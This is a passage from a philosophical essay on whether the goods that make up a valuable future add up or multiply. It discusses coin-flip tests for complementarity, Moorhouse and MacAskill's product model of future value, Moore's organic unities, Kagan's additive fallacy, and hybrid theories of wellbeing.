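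If value is the pure product of the two goods, the matched coin has an expected value of 0.5 and the split coin 0, because a future with only one of the goods is worthless. If value is a sum, both coins have an expected value of 0.5, however unequal the weights. If the goods are substitutes and either one alone gives 0.8 of full value, the split coin has an expected value of 0.8 and the matched coin 0.5. In Keeney's formula for two goods, the matched coin's expected value is higher by ½ × k·k₁k₂, so a preference for it shows that k is positive.

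The weights don't affect the comparison, so the test is useful against the heavy-weights reading of fragility. Someone who thinks that enjoyment is worth 0.95 and novelty 0.05 may be horrified at losing enjoyment, but she should still be indifferent between the two coins.

The test also works when neither good is ever absent. Suppose the levels are 0.9 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. The matched coin leads to (0.9, 0.9) or (0.4, 0.4), and the split coin to (0.9, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.9). Ann's product gives the matched coin (0.81 + 0.16) ÷ 2 = 0.485 and the split coin 0.36, so she prefers the matched coin. Ben's logarithms give both coins the same average, so he is indifferent. Cora's formula gives the matched coin about −3.74 and the split coin about −2.78, so she prefers the split coin. All three agreed about every pair of certain futures with positive levels, but each gives a different answer about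 these coins.

In economics, *The many faces of multivariate risk-taking* (2023) defines a dislike of the matched coin as correlation aversion. It shows that preferences of this sort determine the sign of a cross-derivative of the utility function, which indicates whether more of one good raises or lowers the extra utility from the other. It also notes that some related definitions need adjusting when one or both attributes are undesirable.

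With more than two goods, we can treat all the goods except good i as a single package. The matched coin then offers everything or nothing, and the split coin offers either good i alone or everything except good i. Under a sum, kᵢ and the residual value add up to 1, so the two coins have the same expected value. In the example with three goods worth 0.1 each, these two values add up to only about 0.45, so the matched coin has an expected value of 0.5 and the split coin about 0.23.

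Testing the goods in pairs can also reveal a mixed rule. Suppose consciousness multiplies the average of discovery and friendship. Then the two coins are equally good when the pair is discovery and friendship and consciousness is held fixed, but the matched coin is better when the pair includes consciousness. Comparing every pair would show which goods are critical factors and which belong in the sum.

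### Goodness and attitudes to risk

One objection is that choices between the coin flips may measure how people feel about risk. Ann, Ben and Cora rank futures identically when the outcome is certain, so perhaps they agree about how good each future is and differ only in their willingness to gamble. On Ann's formula, the split coin is safe because both sides give 0.36, while the matched coin gives either 0.81 or 0.16. A cautious person could prefer the safe 0.36 even if value is a product.

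Goods that add up can also be mistaken for complements. Suppose goodness is a sum, with 1 for both goods, 0.5 for one and 0 for neither. Someone who loves risk and ranks gambles by the average of squared goodness gives the matched coin 0.5 and the split coin 0.25. She therefore prefers the matched coin, as she might if the goods were complements.

Abbas's framework uses a value function V for how good the outcomes are and a separate function for the person's attitude to risk over V. In one of his examples, the value of two yearly payments is a discounted sum. Applying a common type of risk aversion to that sum produces a utility function that is a product of two terms, one for each year. This person prefers the split coin, which pays in one year or the other, to the matched coin, which pays in both years or neither, so the product does not show that this year's money and next year's money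 are complements. Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, treated this type of preference as a new form of risk aversion. Of the three separable forms he considered, including the additive form, only the "negative multiplicative form" has it.

The ambiguity comes partly from the word "utility". *Lessons from economics* distinguishes two senses of the word. A person's utility can mean how well off she is, or merely the value of a function that represents her preferences. Amartya Sen and John Weymark used this distinction against John Harsanyi, who had argued from the axioms for gambles to a form of utilitarianism. They objected that the sums in his theorems add up numbers that represent preferences, and that he needed an extra argument to show that those numbers measure wellbeing.

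Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition answers part of the objection by keeping moral scruples about taking risks out of the measurement. It is about which gamble would be better, not which gamble anyone should take, and a person might think that a gamble with other people's futures would be better but very wrong to impose. The definition doesn't remove caution altogether, since someone could still hold that a safe prospect is better than a risky one with the same average goodness.

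A defender can also ask what goodness is if gambles don't measure it. The claim that value is really additive, and that people who favour the matched coin just enjoy risk, assumes a scale of goodness on which value is additive. Some philosophers deny that any such scale exists apart from gambles. Others think we can compare the sizes of improvements directly, as Smith and Dyer's young doctor did with her cities. They can run a version of the test that involves no risk, by asking whether adding novelty is a bigger improvement when there is enjoyment than when there isn't. If both versions indicate complements, the worry about risk is much weaker. If the results differ, anyone who calls the goods "complements" has to specify which scale they mean.

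A preference for the matched coin can be good evidence against a sum even for those who accept a separate scale. Suppose utility is U = φ(V), where φ represents the attitude to risk. If V is a sum and the person is cautious, meaning that each extra unit of goodness adds less utility than the last, the split coin always has the higher expected utility because it avoids the extremes. So if a cautious person chooses the matched coin, V can't be a sum. A preference for the split coin is less informative, since either caution or substitutability would explain it. The test is therefore biased against finding complements in a cautious population.

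The objection fails against strict necessary conditions. If enjoyment and novelty are both necessary, then "only enjoyment", "only novelty" and "neither" are equally worthless. The split coin leads to a worthless future whichever way it lands, while the matched coin has an even chance of a good one, so preferring the matched coin requires no taste for risk. For weaker versions of the fragility claim, the attitude to risk does affect the numbers, but *In Praise of Boredom* states its version in terms of expected value. Expected values can determine which of two uncertain futures is better only if they are calculated from the scale that gambles define.

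## The future's value as a product of many factors

Gambles between the best feasible future and extinction fix a scale for value, which lets us ask what share of the possible value an ordinary future would achieve. Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* uses a toy model in which value is a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free clones would lack diversity, and a future of varied, happy drones engineered for their roles would presumably lack autonomy. Either could fall far short of the ideal.

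### The model and its numbers

In the model, the value V of the future is the product of the levels of N factors. Each level is independent of the others and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

For independent quantities, the average of a product equals the product of the averages. Each factor averages ½, so the average value is (½)^N. With five factors this is 1/32, or about 0.03.

The percentiles take a little more work. With two factors, the chance that V is at most v has two parts. If the first factor is below v, which has probability v, the product must be below v too. If the first factor is at some level x above v, the second must be at most v/x, and adding up these chances for every x from v to 1 gives v × ln(1/v). Writing L for ln(1/v), the total is v(1 + L). Each further factor adds one more term, so for five factors

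P(V ≤ v) = v(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24).

The formula gives 0.75 at v = 0.034 and 0.999 at v = 0.48, which are the essay's figures for the 75th and 99.9th percentiles. The median is about 0.009, so more than half of all futures achieve less than 1% of the value of a perfect one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call the 99.9th percentile "best feasible" in this passage, but define it elsewhere as the 99.99th, which is about 0.64. By the stricter standard, the average future has about 5% of the best feasible value. Only about 0.6% of futures are "mostly great", their term for a future with at least half of the best feasible value.

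Adding factors lowers the value of the future, but the expected average of the factors' levels stays at ½. The average also varies less as factors are added, because high and low levels tend to cancel out. With a hundred factors, almost every future has an average close to ½, while the mean of the product is about 10⁻³⁰. In a product, high levels can't cancel out a low one. The essay gives the example of six factors at 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78 and their product is 0.021, but without the 0.03 the product would be 0.71.

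Moorhouse and MacAskill support the model with two analogies. Individual wealth is distributed roughly as we would expect if it were a product of many factors, and people who do well on every factor end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most of them. This is evidence about how causes combine to produce wealth, which need not resemble how goods combine into value. The second analogy, about wellbeing, is more relevant. Someone whose life is going very well except for severe depression may have a level of wellbeing closer to the median than to that of the best lives. But depression also spoils friendships, work and pleasure, so the example could instead show one problem damaging several goods that add up.

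### Correlated factors

Correlation matters for the same reason as in the coin-flip test. When value is the product of two goods, its mean is ½ on the matched coin and 0 on the split coin. Flipping a separate coin for each good makes the goods independent, so the mean is ¼.

MacAskill applies this point to the uniform model in *How to Make the Future Better*, a later essay in the same series. If all five factors always have the same level x, value is x⁵, which has a mean of 1/6 instead of 1/32. The expected value of the future is therefore more than five times higher, although each factor's average is unchanged.

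He draws the uncomfortable conclusion that it could be better for one decision-maker to settle every important question, even one who would do somewhat worse on each. In the five-factor model, the decision-maker could do much worse, because levels that always match but range only from 0 to about 0.72 give the same expected value as independent levels that range from 0 to 1. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but says it needs care because centralised power has a terrible record, and most of his essay favours spreading power more widely.

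More of one factor can also mean less of another. A civilisation that fills its space with copies of the best possible life has less room for variety. If one factor is always 1 minus the other, the mean of their product is 1/6, compared with ¼ when they are independent. Independence therefore falls between the most optimistic and most pessimistic assumptions.

### Uniform levels and a true zero

The results are very sensitive to the simplifying assumption of a uniform distribution. If each of five independent factors averages 0.9, the mean value is 0.59. It also matters whether the distribution is uniform over the amount of a good or over its value. If we consider every amount equally likely, but value rises with the square root of the amount, each factor averages 2/3 and the mean value with five factors is 0.13. If value rises with the square of the amount, each factor averages 1/3 and the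 mean is 0.004.

The essay also considers only futures in which nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes. Its sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, warns against inferring that great futures are therefore very unlikely. Few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for them. People who aimed successfully at a good future would push all the factors towards 1 together, so the factors would be neither independent nor uniformly distributed.

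No factor reaches exactly 0 in the model, so no future is strictly worthless. But every factor can come as close to 0 as we like, which assumes that any one of them could go badly enough to cancel almost all the value the others produce. If each factor at its worst still preserved half of that value, the mean with five factors would be 0.24.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a critical response to the series, objects that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing. It mentions that humanity might spread suffering wildlife across the universe or give digital minds no moral consideration. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse agreed that the series omits such futures. He said they had wanted to keep the argument focused, and that they did not consider negative futures very unlikely or safe to ignore.

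Letting each factor run from −1 to 1 would not solve the problem, because two disastrous factors would multiply to give a positive value. The usual continuous version of the model has the same difficulty, since a product of many independent positive factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, which has no negative values. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects a plain lognormal for the value that future people get from each unit of resources, because resources can also produce suffering. A fuller model would need to subtract the bad things separately or allow only one factor to be negative.

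### Counting the factors

Each extra factor halves the mean, so the result depends heavily on how many factors are counted. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the authors' summary of their essay, lists thirteen issues that a future society could get wrong, including population ethics, the treatment of digital beings, the allocation of resources in space and views about infinite value. With thirteen independent uniform factors, the mean would be 1/8,192.

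But these issues overlap. The list includes "reflective processes", meaning how a society works out what it values, and a society that reflects badly will probably get several of the other issues wrong too. Many items are also decisions, and one bad decision might damage several goods or none.

We also can't choose N first and then assume that the factors are uniform, because redescribing the same future in more detail would make it look worse. Suppose wellbeing is uniform and we split it into health and relationships. If these were independent and uniform too, their product would usually be much lower than wellbeing was. Their levels would have to lie closer to 1 to leave the value of the future unchanged.

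*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* suggests that hundreds of factors would leave the average future with about 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. About 66 factors are enough to reduce the mean to 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a perfect future, but the 99.99th percentile also falls, to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of that value. The average future therefore still achieves about 0.3% of the best feasible value.

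One commenter on the paper's summary asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures, because the 99.99th percentile would then be a poor measure of how good things can get. With five factors, those futures contain only about 0.2% of the expected value, so the measure works well enough, but with a hundred factors they contain more than 99% of it.

### Product or geometric mean

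The geometric mean of N levels is the Nth root of their product, so it ranks futures exactly as the product does and is also zero whenever any factor is zero. But the two measures give very different shortfalls. If all five levels are ½, the product is 0.03 and the geometric mean is ½. The essay's six-number example has a product of 0.021 and a geometric mean of 0.53.

The geometric mean averages (5/6)⁵, or about 0.40, in the five-factor model. It falls only slightly as factors are added, towards 0.37, so adding factors no longer has a dramatic effect. Taking the geometric mean is the same as multiplying the Nth roots of the levels, which are usually much closer to 1 than the levels themselves. Someone who prefers the geometric mean can therefore accept that the goods multiply and disagree only about how much a given shortfall reduces the future's value.

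We can settle this disagreement by comparing a future with all five levels at ½ to a gamble between a perfect future and extinction. The product is right if that future is only as good as a gamble with a 1-in-32 chance of perfection, and the geometric mean is right if it is as good as a gamble with an even chance.

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time are wonderfully happy and free, with little suffering anywhere. Intuitively, they strongly prefer this future to a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction. The utopia is worth more than 0.1 on the five-factor product only if the geometric mean of its factors is above 0.63, which it might be. They still conclude that their intuition is probably mistaken, partly because of how many things a society could get wrong. The raw product alone can't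 support that conclusion, because we first need a reason to use it rather than its Nth root.

There is a reason to treat value as a product when its factors are quantities that literally multiply. The total view in population ethics, for example, takes value to be the number of people times their average wellbeing, so halving both leaves a quarter of the value. It is less clear that halving both autonomy and diversity should also leave a quarter.

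### From the sum to the minimum

Economists use a family of functions that includes the weighted sum, the geometric mean and the minimum:

V = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + … + wₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The weights w are positive and add up to one. The number ρ determines how easily one good can replace another. Economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which measures how strongly the best mix of goods responds to a change in their relative costs. The elasticity is the same at every mix, so these are called constant elasticity of substitution functions.

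At ρ = 1 the formula is the weighted sum. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes the weighted geometric mean, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. The table shows how much value remains when four of five equally weighted factors are at 1 and the fifth is missing or scarce.

| ρ | Rule | Fifth factor at 0 | Fifth factor at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighted sum | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | | 0.64 | 0.75 |
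| 0.1 | | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0 | 0.63 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0 | 0.36 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0 | 0.10 |

If ρ is 0 or below (an elasticity of substitution of 1 or less), the total value is zero whenever any factor is zero. If ρ is between 0 and 1, losing a factor with weight w leaves (1 − w)^(1/ρ) of the value. The goods count as complements on this scale whenever ρ is below 1, so they can be complements without any of them being necessary. Losing one of five equally weighted goods removes at least 90% of the value only if ρ is below about 0.1.

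When a good is scarce but not absent, it is hard to tell whether ρ is exactly 0. At a level of 0.1, the values in the rows for ρ = 0.1 and ρ = 0 differ by only 0.03.

The raw product is not in this family. When every level is ½, each rule in the table gives ½, but the five-factor product gives 1/32. So how far one good can replace another is a separate question from how much value is lost when all the goods fall short together.

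### Does extreme fragility leave anything to gain?

A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* argued that improvements are nearly useless if value is extremely fragile, even though most futures would then achieve very little of what is possible. If value is a product of very many factors, we will still get plenty of them wrong after any intervention. Raising the future from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum is a tenfold improvement, but the gain is tiny compared with securing a near-optimal future in a world where things tend to go right. The commenter concluded that protecting those worlds from disruption, for instance by preventing a permanent dictatorship, is far more valuable.

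MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors, and accepted the objection for a hundred factors but not necessarily for five. In the uniform model, guaranteeing that one factor is perfect doubles the mean, which adds 0.03 with five factors and less than 10⁻³⁰ with a hundred. In an equally weighted sum, it would add 0.1 with five factors and 0.005 with a hundred. MacAskill suggested that the best prospects for improving the future may be in cases where value is the product of only a few factors.

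He also mentioned worlds in which society has got every factor right except one. In those worlds, raising the last factor from ½ to 1 adds half of all possible value. Another option is to improve many factors together. Suppose we can raise the averages of the five factors by a total of 0.5. Raising one average by the full 0.5 gives a mean product of 0.063, while raising each average by 0.1 gives 0.078.

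The objection also compares fragile and robust worlds as if a perfect future had the same value in both. MacAskill accepted this when the worlds differ in how well people discover and pursue what is good. But he argued that if they differ in which moral theory is true, the best future is set at 100% under both theories only because of the notation, and the stakes might be higher under one of them.

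### Are futures either excellent or nearly worthless?

In the product model, for any N above 1, the probability density is highest near V = 0 and falls steadily to zero at V = 1. Futures therefore cluster only near zero, and the model does not produce the split between near-zero and high-value futures that *Beyond Existential Risk* calls "Dichotomy".

With five factors, about 14% of futures have between a tenth and nine-tenths of the best feasible value, and only about 0.03% have more. Middling futures are about 500 times as common as excellent ones, and they contribute about 64% of the expected value, compared with less than 1% from excellent futures. So making a middling future somewhat better can matter a great deal, even though value is a product.

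If each factor were all or nothing, value would be 1 when every factor succeeded and 0 otherwise, so outcomes would form two clusters. Multiplication alone does not produce these clusters, which depend on how the factors are distributed.

"Nearly worthless" is also a misleading description of the lower cluster, since a tiny share of an enormous value can still be large. Moorhouse cautioned in the discussion thread that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value need not be barren or neutral. He added that even our world with all its harm and pain removed might have only a tiny fraction of the value a great future could achieve.

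## Organic unities and lists of goods as grounds for complementary value

Models that treat value as a product show what would follow if goods multiplied, but they give us no reason to think they do. Moral philosophers have separate reasons for doubting that value is a sum. The best known is G. E. Moore's 1903 argument that a whole can be worth far more or far less than the sum of its parts' separate values.

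### Moore's organic unities

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called wholes in which the two differ "organic". Philosophers now call them organic unities.

Moore's example is a person's consciousness of a beautiful object. He thought that this has great value, whereas the object has little value if nobody is conscious of it, and most people would say none. If consciousness added a large fixed amount of value wherever it occurred, staring at a blank wall would be almost as good as looking at a great painting. But Moore thought that some conscious states are worth very little, even when their object is nearly neutral and so can't be cancelling the value of consciousness. Most of the value must therefore come from the combination.

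Moore gave no numbers, but suppose the unseen painting is worth 1, consciousness of a blank wall is worth 2, and consciousness of the painting is worth 100. The parts' separate values then add up to at most 3 of the 100.

The principle covers much more than complements. Moore also held that two bad things can form a whole much worse than the sum of their badness, and he thought that adding something bad to a good whole might improve it. Goods that partly duplicate each other can form organic unities as well. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm imagined two beautiful paintings that are exactly alike and a beautiful piece of music. Even if contemplating one painting is slightly better than contemplating the music, contemplating a painting and the music seems better than contemplating both paintings. The paintings are substitutes, so losing one would remove less value than that painting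 has on its own.

Moore also called each part a "necessary condition" of the good that the whole constitutes, which is a much weaker claim than the fragility claim. He was contrasting parts with means. A lamp that lights a painting is a means to appreciating it, and under other laws of nature the same appreciation might exist without the lamp. Beauty is part of the appreciation of beauty, so that appreciation could not exist without it under any laws of nature. Every whole needs its parts in this sense, including a whole whose value is a plain sum. Removing beauty destroys the appreciation of beauty but may leave friendship and knowledge as they were.

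Later in *Principia Ethica*, Moore argued that the greatest goods by far are personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty, and that both are complex organic unities. The values of organic unities can still be added together. If these two goods are equally valuable and their values add, a future that lost all enjoyment of beauty would keep half its value, unless affection also depends on beauty.

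### Where the extra value belongs

The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguished two interpretations of Moore's principle in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (1998). Let v(a) and v(b) be the values of two goods on their own. On the holistic interpretation, which was Moore's, the goods keep these values and the whole contributes something extra:

V(a, b) = v(a) + v(b) + w(a, b).

On the conditionality interpretation, which Christine Korsgaard has defended, the goods themselves change value when they come together, so there is no extra term:

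V(a, b) = v(a | b) + v(b | a).

Here v(a | b) is the value that a has in the presence of b. Moore denied that a's value can depend on b in this way. He compared inferring a part's value from the value of its whole to concluding that each of two stones is two because together they number two.

Either formula can make the two goods complements. Adding b to an otherwise empty world increases its value by v(b). On the holistic formula, adding b to a world that already contains a increases its value by v(b) + w(a, b), so the goods are complements when w is positive. On the conditionality formula, they are complements when the sum of their values is higher with both present than it would be if each kept the value it has alone. Suppose unseen beauty is worth 0, consciousness of something neutral is worth 0.1 and consciousness of beauty is worth 1. Moore would say that w is 0.9. A conditionalist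 might say that beauty rises to 0.6 and consciousness to 0.4, or that beauty rises to 0.9 and consciousness stays at 0.1. The total is 1 in each case, so it doesn't determine which division is correct.

Hurka showed that the two interpretations can always reach the same conclusions about overall value, so the fragility claim doesn't depend on which is right. Philosophers still disagree about them for other reasons. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, used a link between values and reasons to argue that even a thing's intrinsic value can vary with its context. *Two kinds of holism about values* replies that keeping intrinsic values fixed preserves that link better and avoids positing unnecessary values.

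The conditionality formula differs from the additive view, even though it has only plus signs. Additive separability requires each term to depend on only one dimension, and v(a | b) depends on two. Someone can therefore believe that every whole is worth exactly the sum of what its parts are worth within it and still think that losing one part would ruin all the others.

### Kagan's additive fallacy

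Moore's principle also threatens a common method in ethics, which tests whether a factor matters by varying it while keeping everything else the same. In 1975 James Rachels compared two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. One drowns the boy, while the other finds him already drowning and stands by as he dies. Neither man seems to have behaved worse than the other, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

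Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to this inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, the inference assumes that a morally relevant factor makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. Kagan traced this assumption to what he called the Additive Assumption, that the moral status of an act is the sum of the separate effects of its factors. The entry describes two of his objections. First, we can find another matched pair in which killing does seem far worse than letting die, so if one pair could settle the general question, the two pairs would prove contradictory answers. Second, Kagan asked why we should add the factors instead of multiplying them or combining them in some other way.

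The inference can fail when goods multiply. If value is enjoyment times novelty, two futures without enjoyment both score zero, even if one is full of novelty and the other is endlessly repetitive. Someone who compared only these two futures would wrongly conclude that novelty never matters. Judging the worth of discovery only by a civilisation with nobody conscious in it would be just as misleading.

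But multiplication invalidates Rachels's inference only when another factor is zero. If enjoyment is above zero, changing the amount of novelty always changes the product, so a factor that made no difference in such a pair of cases would be irrelevant everywhere, just as in a sum. The size of the difference does vary from pair to pair, so even a contrast that correctly shows that a good matters can't show how much it matters elsewhere.

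Pointing out the fallacy shows that additivity needs an argument, not that it is false. Kagan's contrasting pairs are evidence against additivity for anyone who shares both intuitions, although they concern the moral status of acts rather than the value of outcomes. The same caution applies to defenders of fragility, because removing novelty from an otherwise perfect future doesn't show how much novelty matters in a future that also falls short in several other ways.

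### Redescribing the parts so that the sum returns

Defenders of additivity can agree with Moore about which wholes are good but argue that he divided them into the wrong parts.

Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, discusses malicious pleasure. John's being pleased at Mary's pain is bad, with a value of, say, −10. One part of this state is that John is pleased. If that part has a value of +5 and the other parts have a value of 0, the whole is worth 15 less than the sum of its parts, which makes it an organic unity.

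Zimmerman thinks the mistake is to assign +5 to "John is pleased". Because this doesn't specify what pleases John, it describes too little for the state to be good, bad or neutral. Zimmerman calls such states evaluatively inadequate. If John's pleasure were good, he argues, there would be something to celebrate whenever anyone enjoyed another person's suffering. A state has *basic* value when it has value but none of its parts do, and the value of a larger whole can be the sum of the basic values within it.

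We could save the sum in the case of Yudkowsky's unconscious agent with the same kind of move, by counting discoveries only when they are enjoyed. On Zimmerman's account, "someone makes a discovery" would be evaluatively inadequate, while "someone makes a discovery and enjoys it" might have basic value.

How much additivity then rules out depends on the size of the items. Zimmerman's framework is meant to accommodate every theory of value, including an extreme one on which only the entire world has value. On that theory the sum has a single term, so additivity is trivially true. With smaller items, additivity is a substantive claim, because it means that items can't affect one another's value. If the items are single experiences, described only by what they are like from the inside, the millionth replay of a superb experience is as good as the first. To count the replays as worthless, an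 additive theory needs items long enough to include the repetition.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, examines a different form of redescription, proposed by Graham Oddie. It starts from a view associated with Kant, on which happiness improves the life of a virtuous person but makes things worse if the person is vicious. Brown gives the four combinations these illustrative values:

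| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

No sum of a term for virtue and a term for happiness can produce this table, because happiness adds 2 in the first row and subtracts 2 in the second. Oddie solves this by replacing happiness with desert, meaning that a person gets what she deserves. If virtue is worth 4 and getting what one deserves is worth 2, the four totals are 4 + 2, 4 + 0, 0 + 0 and 0 + 2, as in the table.

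But this method can't turn a strict necessary condition into a sum. If happiness and virtue together are worth 1 and the other three combinations are worth 0, no choice of independent features makes these values additive, as Oddie showed. In a two-by-two table of the four outcomes, with one feature for the rows and another for the columns, additive values would give both diagonals the same total. But wherever we put the 1, its diagonal totals 1 and the other totals 0.

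The same argument shows that many weaker versions of fragility can't be additive. If the best outcome is worth 1 and each of the other three is worth at least 0 but less than ½, the diagonal containing the best outcome totals at least 1 and the other diagonal totals less than 1. So for two goods, no relabelling of this kind can make severe fragility additive.

Brown considers Oddie's version of additivity too restrictive. If exactly five outcomes differ in value, no set of independent features can describe them all, and nothing would count as additive. Brown's own version counts as a part any statement that follows from a full description of the outcome, including statements containing "or" and "not". He adds up only parts that don't overlap. If the value of "X and Y" were always the value of X plus the value of Y, then "X and X" would be twice as valuable as X, and everything would have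 a value of zero.

With that restriction, any values whatever for complete outcomes can be written as a sum. Take the most fragile case, in which a future with both consciousness and discovery is worth 1 and a future without either one of them is worth 0. Brown's formula assigns these values to the smallest statements:

- "Consciousness and discovery are not both present": −2/3.
- "There is no consciousness without discovery": 1/3.
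- "There is no discovery without consciousness": 1/3.
- "At least one of them is present": 1/3.

In a future with both goods, all the statements but the first are true, and the total is 1. In each of the other futures, the first statement and two of the others are true, which gives −2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 0, so the sum expresses a strict necessary condition.

One might object that we chose the values of the parts only to get the right totals, so they don't explain anything. Brown agrees that saying the parts explain the value of the whole would be a significant further claim, and he finds it very implausible. He argues that additivity doesn't constrain the value of complete outcomes when the parts are statements like these, which can't be true on their own. At least one of two goods can't be present unless a particular one is, just as nothing can be red without being a particular shade of red.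 Material parts, by contrast, can exist on their own. We could cut a painting in half and hang each half separately. If the painting is good because of the contrast between its halves, neither half has that contrast alone, so additivity does constrain the painting's value and is probably false.

Anyone who rejects the fragility claim because value is additive must therefore specify what is being added. Brown's unrestricted version of additivity doesn't support the objection, because it is compatible with even the most extreme fragility. The objection needs a sum over goods that a future could lack separately, such as consciousness, novelty and friendship, and the disagreement with Moore began over sums of that kind.

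### What a list of goods leaves out

Moore's examples concern the value of the world. A similar debate about what is good for a person has produced more definite rules. Objective-list theories of wellbeing hold that certain things, such as knowledge, achievement, virtue and the appreciation of beauty, are good for us whether or not we want or enjoy them. Many versions also list pleasure. Such a list specifies which things are good but not how they combine.

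The simplest rule for combining the goods on a list is to add up their values. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, describes a familiar objection to this rule. If pleasure is one item in the sum, a life with enough mindless pleasure, such as that of eating chocolate, could be ideal even if it contained nothing else of value. A life of great achievement without any pleasure could also be ideal, which troubles many people just as much.

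One reply is that the goods need to be balanced, so that more knowledge improves a life more when the person has had a lot of pleasure and little knowledge. Hurka notes that this makes a mixture best for most people in most circumstances, although an immense amount of pleasure could still, in theory, make up for having no knowledge. A preference for a mixture doesn't show that the goods are complements, because an additively separable function, in which each good contributes independently of the other, can also favor one. Suppose the value of a life is √p + √k, where p is pleasure and k is knowledge, so that each good adds less as its own level rises. One unit of each then scores 2, while 2 units of one and none of the other score about 1.41. But 4 units of pleasure with no knowledge also score 2.

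Derek Parfit suggested a stronger view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists think that only pleasure is good for us, while their opponents favour a list of activities such as gaining knowledge, loving and being aware of beauty. Parfit wrote that each side might have seen only half of the truth. Perhaps what is good for someone is to engage in these activities while strongly wanting to, and the activity or the desire alone has "little or no value". He did not develop this possibility into a theory.

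Others have developed theories of this type, which philosophers call hybrid theories because they require both a certain attitude and a worthwhile object for it. Susan Wolf thinks a life gets meaning from active engagement in projects of worth, so a worthy project that bores someone gives their life no meaning, and neither does a worthless one they love. Kagan has explored the idea that wellbeing consists in enjoying objective goods. Robert Adams connects a person's good with the enjoyment of what is excellent.

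Hurka distinguishes radical hybrid theories, in which neither half has value alone, from moderate ones, in which each half has some value alone and the combination has more. Parfit's phrase "little or no" is compatible with both. Wolf's view is moderate, because she thinks meaning is only one of the things that make a life good.

Let E be the level of enjoyment and A the average level of four worthwhile activities, all between 0 and 1. The table compares how much of a perfect life's value remains under each rule after each of three losses. The weights in the moderate hybrid are illustrative.

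| Rule | No enjoyment | No worthwhile activity | One of four activities lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive list: ½E + ½A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Moderate hybrid: 0.2E + 0.2A + 0.6EA | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Radical hybrid: EA | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Every item strictly necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a radical hybrid theory, a life is worthless if it lacks enjoyment or contains nothing worth enjoying. More than one loss could therefore remove all value, as Yudkowsky's essay requires. But losing any one activity removes only the value it contributed, because activities are alternative ways of having something worth enjoying. Losing discovery would remove all value only if love, beauty and the rest had no value without it, and Parfit's suggestion doesn't imply this.

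Wellbeing is also distinct from the value of an outcome. Kagan distinguishes how well off a person is from how good her life is, and he allows that knowledge she doesn't enjoy might improve her life without making her better off. A future full of such lives could then have value even though nobody in it had any wellbeing. A hybrid theory of wellbeing makes the value of the whole future fragile only if we add that other things matter very little or not at all.

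### Hurka's case for adding the halves

Hurka doubts that hybrid theories need organic unities. Someone who reads a poem without enjoying it while enjoying a piece of chocolate has both pleasure and a worthwhile activity, but Parfit and Wolf had in mind pleasure *in the poem*. Hurka concludes that the activity must be combined with an attitude that fits its object, rather than with pleasure as such, and he argues that such attitudes are a form of virtue. Virtue is usually on the objective list already, so both parts of the combination are objective goods that may have considerable value separately.

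Hurka then tests each half without the other. Suppose Picasso paints, or Tiger Woods plays golf, only for money, and would happily count blades of grass if it paid better. His life is also full of other pleasures. A radical hybrid theory implies that his life is no better than if he counted blades of grass for the same money. Hurka finds this hard to accept, because the painting and the golf are still excellent. To test the other half, Hurka imagines Aristotle enjoying what he wrongly takes to be his knowledge of the laws of motion. Aristotle lacks the knowledge but has the right attitude, which Hurka thinks is significantly good.

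If both halves are valuable separately, we can infer little about how they combine from the fact that a life is worse without one of them. Suppose knowledge with a fitting attitude to it is worth 1, and knowledge alone is worth 0.5. The attitude might be worth 0.5 by itself, in which case the two add up, or it might be worth 0.1 and the combination might supply the other 0.4. Hurka says it is hard to judge whether the combination adds any value of its own. He leans towards a plain sum, partly because he sees no extra value when someone's pleasure in another person's happiness is based on a true belief. But he allows that a hybrid theory may be correct.

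The coin-flip test would be more informative than either half considered separately. Someone who thinks the halves add up should be indifferent between the matched coin and the split coin, while a radical hybrid theorist should clearly prefer the matched one.

Hurka's cases are good evidence against the view that achievement is worthless unless the person cares about it for its own sake. We can't infer much from them about a universe without consciousness, because his Picasso is conscious and enjoys other things. Hurka also borrows a harder case from Alexander Sarch, about a man who can't feel pleasure or pain but achieves remarkable things. Sarch thinks this life is better than an equally joyless one spent watching paint dry, and Hurka agrees. If they are right, enjoyment isn't necessary for value. But Sarch's man also seems to be conscious, so we can still ask whether an achievement has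 to enter anyone's experience to have value.

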